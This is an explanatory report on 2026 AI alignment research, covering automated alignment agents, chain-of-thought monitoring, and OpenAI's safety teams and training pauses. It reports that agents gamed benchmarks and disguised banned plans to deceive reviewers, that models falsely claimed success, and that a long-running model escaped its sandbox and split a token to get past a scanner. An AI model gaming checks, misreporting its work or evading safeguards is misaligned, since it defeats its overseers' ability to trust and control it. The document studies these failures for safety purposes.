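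A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), calls the method used in this trial the agents' most effective, but the full report gives its PGR as 0.78, well below the best. The researchers suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak and that a better way of eliciting its preferences might have helped. They tried only one method, so the result is weak evidence of failure, but there is no evidence yet that the gains carry over to a commercial model.

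The agents also tried to game the score. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the strong model choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also grouped the programs by the AI model that had written them and worked out which models were more often correct. Some agents retrained from many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score highest. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose.

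The researchers had tried to remove shortcuts from the data, and none of them had predicted these hacks. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the hacks only at a very tight limit of around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers detected and disqualified the offending entries, but some shortcuts in mathematics and code had also passed a test on harder or separately collected problems. Such tests are the standard way to catch a method that has only learned the quirks of its data. Wen and colleagues now recommend testing every such method on entirely new datasets, and Anthropic adds that people should inspect the methods as well as the results.

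### Ten alignment failures

The second study dealt with faults that developers already try to train out of their models, rather than a research puzzle. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, starting from four other agents' survey of published methods. For each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, and a monitoring model checked the code against the paper. The rules forbade using test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it.

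The score started from several public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the small model's score before training, and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven results. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and if any share is zero, the geometric mean is zero too. A method therefore had to improve the score on every benchmark for that failure.

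| Failure | Behaviour measured | Gap closed by the best method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | 96 |
| Deception | Stating what the model knows to be false under pressure | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data it processes | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67 |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape what it writes | 60 |
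| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it should not | 57 |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's mistaken belief | 26 |

For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, although the researchers had already used the hidden benchmark to help choose which method to test on them. Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke a behaviour and a judge scores the response, provided a cleaner test. The methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every Petri comparison. When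 the agents had only one benchmark to work on, their methods did not generalise.

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. But Chen and colleagues report in the appendices that instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse in performance but did not show that the models were as capable as before.

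#### The comparison with 28 researchers

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training hardware, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers.

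They do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could read their own results and try again. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction that any researcher would make after a first run.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. The hidden benchmarks protect somewhat against mistaking luck for progress, but they don't correct the scores in the comparison.

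One of Anthropic's charts makes the difference look even larger. For deception, it shows 85 per cent for the agents and 20 per cent for people, but the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages all six human ideas. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude more modestly that people could choose the benchmarks, agents could search for promising methods, and people could then refine what the agents find.

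#### Training a stronger Claude

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. Training on the best one, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score across the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

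This is the closest of these experiments to the situation developers care about, and the result is impressive for so little data. But the score came from Petri audits, which were also Sonnet 5's optimization target, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Anthropic calls the winning dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, though the two aren't directly comparable because production training has to address many problems beyond these ten, such as political bias.

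### The case for delegating alignment

These studies are early steps towards a larger plan, which OpenAI's Superalignment team adopted in 2023. Developers would build an automated researcher about as able as a human one, check that it is trustworthy, and have it work out how to align stronger systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a version in which each generation of agents gathers the evidence that the next is safe, then hands the work over to it. This is attractive because people only have to check the first generation themselves, while it is still weak enough to understand. Each part of the plan needs a separate test.

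#### Is the researcher good enough?

The agents already look competitive with experienced researchers at raising a score that people have chosen. In the August study, they did as well without a human starting idea as with one. But they still drew on published work. Of their sycophancy methods, 98 per cent used one published technique, and in a single trial without the survey of earlier papers, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent.

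People also picked the problems and built the tests. Critics of automated research say that models lack taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues reply that many quick attempts may make up for this. That is plausible when an attempt takes half an hour. But Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days, which would make hundreds of attempts impractical.

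#### Can anyone check that it is trustworthy?

In the August study, a monitor read 1,601 records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to score higher by chance. In others, the agent copied the format of a benchmark into its training data or disguised a banned plan to deceive the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result.

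A low rate of detected cheating could mean that the agents rarely cheat or that they hide it well. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Anthropic accepts that the monitor might not catch cheating by future models. So the check works about as well as could be hoped on agents that don't hide their intentions, but the plan requires it to work on the first agents that can do the research unaided, which will be more capable than these.

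Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, grant this premise and ask whether the plan would then succeed. They assume that no agent is scheming, meaning secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own. Such agents can still cut corners, and they cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples.

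#### Can it align something stronger?

Their objection is strongest when researchers have to turn many experiments into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, which has no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Researchers can't release a powerful model in a dangerous setting to see what happens, so they test weaker models or artificial scenarios, then judge what the results imply about the real case. An agent trained on human approval of such judgements would learn to repeat human errors.

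Individually sound experiments can still lead to a false conclusion if they share a mistaken assumption. Suppose a scheming model has a 50 per cent chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all ten about once in 1,000 tries. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every test. Its chance of passing all ten is then about 10 per cent, roughly 100 times higher.

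Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the problem will be worse with AI agents, because copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share blind spots. Shared blind spots could easily arise in a setup like the August study's, where Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, ran the Petri audits and judged the results. Agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers do not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice, leaving the ones they miss.

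Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, and eventually learned they were wrong. But if a developer releases a powerful model because it mistakenly believes the model is safe, the correction might come too late.

Developers could try to train agents to make these judgements better. One way is to train them on similar tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. Weak-to-strong training also depends on skills carrying over in this way. But to confirm that a skill has carried over, someone must be able to recognise a good answer to the harder task, which is the original difficulty. Another way is to break the judgement into parts, as in debate. Experts will still disagree about some parts,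 and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain parts that depend on one another.

Their paper makes an argument without reporting an experiment, so it can't show how often these errors would occur. People who do alignment research without AI face most of the same problems, so the case against delegating it to AI depends on the claim that reviewers miss more errors in AI work than in human work. That claim is plausible but untested. In the April study, Wen and colleagues could still follow the agents' methods and needed far less time to check them than to invent them. But those methods were for raising a single number, and checking them mostly meant reading code.

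### Starting with problems that can be measured

Anthropic replies that agents can start with problems that have a clear score, which would leave people more time for the vaguer ones. If the agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train agents for harder judgements, such as which research projects are worth doing. Chen and colleagues add that this is a comparatively safe place to start, because a benchmark shows whether a fix works and no agent has to persuade a person that it does.

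The first half of this reply is convincing, because reducing deception or jailbreaks is worth doing whatever happens later, and the agents did it cheaply. But a benchmark still depends on a human judgement about what to measure, and in April the agents readily found ways to raise their scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure. Failures that are new or very rare have no benchmark. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to designing good evaluations, which would leave people with the part of the work that Bowkis and colleagues consider hardest to get right.

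The second half of the reply needs a method that works on judgements nobody can score. So far, the best of the agents' methods achieved a PGR of 0.97 on one task with known answers, but 0.47 on another. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to gather evidence before anyone has to rely on the plan. Researchers could give agents questions from projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the answers exist but the agents have not seen them. They could also have one team use an agent to plant errors in a collection of papers and see how many a second team finds with an agent's help. With human-made errors for comparison, this trial would directly test whether mistakes in research done by AI are harder to catch.

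## Reading a model's written reasoning

Debate, weak-to-strong training and automated research all depend on judging what a model produces. Overseers can sometimes also see how the model produced it, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. In Anthropic's August study, the monitor that caught agents cheating read their reasoning as well as their code.

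A second model can read all the reasoning that a widely used model writes, which is too much for any person to read. OpenAI uses one to monitor GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor reads the reasoning and actions of every internal Astra session that uses tools, and alerts staff who can stop the work.

### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

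The case for relying on a model's written reasoning comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. The paper gives two reasons to expect useful evidence in this reasoning. Models tend to reason in text even when they don't need to, and they must do so on hard enough tasks. The second reason is stronger because training can change a tendency.

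Nearly all frontier models are built on the transformer, a type of network that passes text through a fixed stack of layers to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. During that pass, information only moves up the stack. A result from the top layers can get back to the bottom only as a written token, which the model reads when it produces the next one. So if a problem needs more successive steps than one pass allows, the model has to do some of the work through the text it writes.

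Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, worked out how much reasoning fits into one pass. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of calculations between one readable point and the next, where calculations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, then add the two results. For the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 that they analysed, they found

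$$\text{depth} \le 4370 + 8 \log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 4,490 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps, while every token the model writes lets it begin another pass. The figure is an upper limit, and it doesn't tell anyone how much scheming would fit into 4,490 steps.

The argument also shows only that information passes through the text, not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect that they usually can, because models learn from human writing and so tend to use words as people do. They are less sure that the most serious harms require long reasoning. Sabotage that needs planning and concealment probably does, but a model that already has authority over something important might do damage with very little reasoning.

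### Faithful, legible and monitorable

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, legible if a reader can follow it, and monitorable if it reveals enough to catch bad behaviour. It can have some of these properties without the others. In one of OpenAI's tests, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The reasoning was legible but not faithful, and it would not have revealed the opinion's influence to a monitor.

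A model's written reasoning can be monitorable without being a complete account of its thinking. If a model writes "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, a monitor can detect the exploit even if the model leaves out most of the thinking behind it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, sometimes switches to Chinese while reasoning about a question asked in English, so the user may be unable to follow reasoning that an AI monitor could read easily.

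Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly because they cannot fully interpret a model's internal computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an AI model to score two properties it can judge from the text, legibility and coverage. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the answer. Five models scored 97 to 99.9 per cent for legibility and 95 to 99.4 per cent for coverage on difficult questions they had answered correctly. These scores are very high, but the questions came from benchmarks that gave the models no incentive to hide anything.

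Experiments with misleading hints are less encouraging. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied models whose reasoning is open to inspection and found that in 11.8 per cent of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. When the reasoning did acknowledge the hint, the answer left it out 55.4 per cent of the time. Reading the reasoning therefore helps a great deal, but it doesn't catch every case.

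Results like these once led many researchers to dismiss the chain of thought as unfaithful. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, reply that it is mostly unfaithful on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it to get the right answer. Their team at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 and found that models struggled to evade monitors when a task required written reasoning. On this view, overseers can trust the text most when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. As models improve, they can do harder tasks without it.

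### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied monitors that read a reasoning model's chain of thought while it worked. Korbak and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such monitors can catch more misbehaviour than ones that see only actions. If developers penalise the model during training whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by no longer writing down what it is doing, and both receive the same reward. Korbak and colleagues, again citing Baker's study, warn that such training may make the reasoning a less faithful record.

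OpenAI therefore tries to keep automated graders, the models that score answers during training, from seeing the reasoning. Its monitors do read the reasoning on its largest training runs, and staff use what the monitors find to repair faulty rewards and test environments, according to the OpenAI job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*. Korbak and colleagues point out that even this could have an effect over many runs, if developers keep fixing the problems that models write about and miss the ones they don't.

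The separation has also failed by accident. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some of its training runs. The analysis made OpenAI less concerned about these incidents, though it still expects enough training pressure on the reasoning to degrade monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, mostly agreed with the analysis.

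Some researchers prefer to train the reasoning deliberately. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that restored much of the monitorability of models whose reasoning had deteriorated, in some cases because of direct pressure from a monitor. The method also improved models whose reasoning had not deteriorated. This is promising, but a developer would have to know that the training had made the model more open, rather than just teaching it to write what monitors look for. Korbak and colleagues did not rule out such methods, and thought a small loss of monitorability might be worth a large improvement in alignment.

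### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them when deciding what to train or release. OpenAI has since released much of its test suite so that other companies can report comparable figures. The tests check whether a monitor can tell whether a hint influenced an answer, which steps a model took, or whether the output has a property such as cheating. The usual score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

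On these tests, Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes little or none. When researchers compared longer reasoning of equal length, the difference largely disappeared in several tests, but not in the health test with the patient's opinion or in one other. A monitor given only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI considers only part of this a real improvement. The monitor given everything, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse with Astra.

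OpenAI also measures how well a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Low scores are reassuring because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. These results are an early warning more than a measure of harm, since *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found across 12 models that the link between a model's control over its reasoning and its monitorability depends on the task. Models can sometimes escape monitoring of their reasoning, although in one set of sabotage tests a highly sensitive monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt.

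The more basic problem is how much Astra can do without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time they would take a human. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) would require a developer to show that its model cannot cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, which gets harder as the model can do more without it.

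OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests found the model better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. But the monitor judged the models by their chains of thought, so some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less. Tests of the models' actions are better evidence here. On very difficult hacking exercises with a tempting target that was off limits, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 per cent of attempts and Astra never did. OpenAI acknowledges that these exercises cover only a narrow range of situations.

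OpenAI has not yet explained why Astra's control over its reasoning rose so sharply during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes in the model's design did not cause the rise. It says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical reading of the system card, predicts that within a year monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it. Google DeepMind is also preparing for that possibility. Shah and Farquhar expect to rely next on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model on the assumption that it may be misaligned.

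### Designs that reason less in text

Two days before Astra's release, the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of it as a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Reasoning that is less visible is also harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on it.

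How much of a model's reasoning becomes unreadable to an overseer depends on the design. Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them four times. Each token then takes 120 layers of computation, twice as many as before, but the model still has to write the token before it can continue. Other experimental designs pass their internal state from one token to the next without turning it into words. Over 10,000 tokens, a 60-layer model of this kind could run 600,000 layers in sequence without producing readable text, and an overseer trying to learn its plans might have nothing to read until it acted.

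Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning readable, and that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is much closer to the first case than the second. Several of the critics Kahn interviewed accepted that Astra's reasoning might not be much harder to read, but feared that Astra would normalize the technique and that other companies would use it more heavily.

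*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) is a Google DeepMind study of a model that drafts a passage and revises it over several rounds. It concluded that the model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, partly because people can read the drafts. A rule against all new designs would therefore be too broad. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a more precise test in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They count a point in the computation as readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, and its developers have neither added outputs without such meanings nor retrained it to use the words as a code for something else.

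A developer can apply this test before training begins, while the design is still easy to change. By this measure, the depth of openly available models has grown slowly in recent years. But the measure is meant to exclude the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, even when that training makes the text unreadable. If OpenAI is right that Astra's design did not cause its greater control over its reasoning, a limit on depth would not have prevented that control. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

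If only one developer gives up opaque designs, its competitors could offer equally capable models at lower prices. Customers would then move to the models that nobody can read, so the developer would lose business and might protect very little. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, warned Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Pachocki has himself raised concerns about an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI's research leaders say that preserving monitorability "requires an industrywide commitment", according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, had circulated a proposal inside the company for an industry-wide agreement.

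Secrecy makes a joint promise difficult to check. When Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees', it excluded model architectures from what its employees should share. A published depth figure would reveal less than the design, but outsiders would still need a way to confirm that the company had calculated it honestly.

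## Alignment teams at OpenAI

Alignment researchers at a frontier developer depend on their employer for access to its models, computing power and any say in what it trains next. OpenAI has changed these arrangements several times since 2023, sometimes giving alignment researchers their own team and sometimes placing them under its research leaders. Team names do not reliably describe the work. One team with "alignment" in its name mostly explained the company's purpose, and some of the teams that study how to supervise models do not use the word.

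### From the first alignment team to Superalignment

Before July 2023, Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment team. He had joined in 2021, after working on recursive reward modelling at DeepMind. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), the team trained models on human feedback, trained models to help people evaluate answers, and trained models to do alignment research. Training on human feedback had an immediate commercial use, while the other two kinds of work were mainly preparation for models that people could no longer judge unaided.

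On 5 July 2023 OpenAI created a team to learn how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline for the work. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and most of the earlier alignment team joined them. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 24), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027.

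The Superalignment team was set up to prepare for superintelligence, while other staff were responsible for OpenAI's existing products. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher and to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its techniques would detect the worst kinds of misalignment. In December 2023 it published its weak-to-strong experiments, in which weaker models supervised stronger ones.

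### The promised fifth of OpenAI's compute

Along with the deadline, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power, or compute, that it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. The compute was for work on aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI expected many teams besides Superalignment to contribute. Press reports often describe the pledge more broadly, as 20 per cent of OpenAI's compute for the Superalignment team.

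OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would become a smaller share of its total as it bought more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 by 2027, the pledge would still be 20 units, or 2 per cent of the later total. Even so, it was a large commitment for research with no product attached, and Leike said at the time that 20 per cent was not a small amount.

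Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the compute OpenAI had promised, citing half a dozen anonymous people familiar with its work, whose accounts agreed. Having until 2027 to deliver would be a weak defense for OpenAI, since an even schedule would have provided about a fifth of the promised amount in the team's first ten months. Compute used by other teams may have counted toward the promise, but this is hard to check because OpenAI never said which work would count.

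OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. In May 2024 its co-lead Ilya Sutskever left the company, and Jan Leike, the other co-lead, resigned soon after, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

OpenAI's next team with a similar name, Mission Alignment, had the different job of helping employees and the public understand the company's mission of making AGI benefit humanity. Josh Achiam led it from September 2024, and OpenAI closed it in February 2026. The closure is little evidence of how much technical alignment research OpenAI does, though some people took it as the end of another safety team.

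### What the 2026 teams build

OpenAI's job advertisements give the clearest descriptions of its current teams. They show what managers want built, but not how many people or how much compute each team has.

OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes a team that supervises AI agents as they work. The team has built systems that review code and monitor the actions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It also uses the monitors' findings, and cases where people stepped in, to train later models. A model trained this way may learn to evade the monitor, as with training on written reasoning, so the team also tries to keep the oversight systems independent of the training they inform. Its projects usually take three to six months.

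OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that trains models to understand what a user is asking for, do it within safety limits, check the result and report failures honestly. One of its methods is the confession, a report the model writes after its answer, in which it should admit if it invented a fact, ignored an instruction or exploited a flaw in the reward. The training presumably has to reward an honest confession separately from the answer, since a model penalized for admitting faults would learn not to admit them. It also needs a way to tell whether the confession is true, which is easiest when someone can check the answer.

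The CoT (chain-of-thought) Monitorability team studies when overseers can rely on a model's written reasoning as evidence. OpenAI wants the team to run monitors on its largest training runs and find out which stages of training, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, damage or improve that evidence. The team also looks for other ways to audit models.

These three teams belong to the Alignment group, but another group, Safety Systems, has advertised for similar work. The job listing *Researcher, Safety Oversight* includes scalable oversight among its subjects, and *Researcher, Misalignment Research* involves demonstrating how badly a misaligned AGI could behave. *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI. That role is in Preparedness, a team best known for testing dangerous capabilities, but its listing puts scalable oversight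 first among its subjects.

| Team | Group | What it builds or studies |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Oversight | Alignment | Code reviewers and monitors for agents' actions |
| Alignment Science | Alignment | Training for following intent and admitting failures |
| CoT Monitorability | Alignment | Tests of written reasoning, and monitors for large training runs |
| Safety Oversight | Safety Systems | Ways for people and AI to oversee frontier models |
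| Misalignment Research | Safety Systems | Demonstrations and measurements of future misalignment |
| Preparedness (self-improvement role) | Safety Systems | Automated audits, stress tests of monitors, and safety cases |

At least four of the six teams work on scalable oversight, under various names. Some overlap is useful because a second team may notice what the first has missed, but overlap also makes it harder to tell who is responsible when a monitor fails.

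### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Wired report on a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became the team's interim head. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

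A month later, a dispute began over whether OpenAI's Preparedness team still existed. The company had created it in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. The original Preparedness Framework, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, required the team to examine the limits of what frontier models could do, run the tests and combine the results in reports. Its main job was therefore capability testing, although part of its later work was on alignment.

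The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's frontier safety policy, a published document that links dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. Its second version, in use since the release of o3 and o4-mini, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and decides whether a model has reached a threshold such as High. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the group reports to OpenAI's leadership and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

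The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added that the company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. OpenAI then told Constantin's publication that it had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

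The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that specialists are responsible for separate risks and report to the same executive. They differ on whether these specialists are still a team. An advertisement that OpenAI was still running in October mentions "the Preparedness team", which slightly supports the company's account, though companies often reuse old text.

Combining the results is important for safety because an agent that hacks its way out of a test shows both a cyber capability and an alignment failure, and a specialist in either could miss part of the problem. The change may matter very little if Jain's staff still combine their findings, but if they don't, one of the jobs that the framework's first version assigned to Preparedness is no longer being done.

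### Pauses in training and use

OpenAI stopped some of its own work at least three times in 2026, and each time a model had got past its restrictions.

| When | What prompted the pause | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| By early summer | A long-running model evaded its restrictions during internal use | Staff access to that model |
| July and August | The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Many research tasks that ran code, and reinforcement learning on models meant for release |
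| September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training and internal use of the most capable models |

#### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of a model that could work on a problem for days. The model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark's rules asked for a submission on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to cut it off from outside systems. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox, found one, and posted its results on GitHub.

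In another case, a scanner detected a password-like token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces, rejoined them when it ran the program, and openly said it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads a whole session instead of judging each action alone. When researchers replayed some of the failed sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating was generous in at least one case, where the model had issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop. The command did no harm only because it timed out.

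#### Evidence of alignment during training

The August changes went further because they affected training itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. The largest run restarted on 28 August.

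OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model tested only after training may already have used tools or reached other systems while it was learning. OpenAI therefore applied its alignment methods at more stages of training. These methods include reward models that are better at spotting unsafe behaviour and training that makes models more honest about what they did.

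OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run or test that used tools. Small classifiers now read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour, the same time the long-running model needed to find a way out of its sandbox.

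All this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used to run models for the monitored work. The Superalignment pledge was also for 20 per cent, but it was a fixed amount for research, whereas the compute used for monitoring rises as OpenAI uses its models more. Most of the monitoring compute goes towards catching misbehaviour by current models, and may do little to solve the problem that Superalignment was set up to study.

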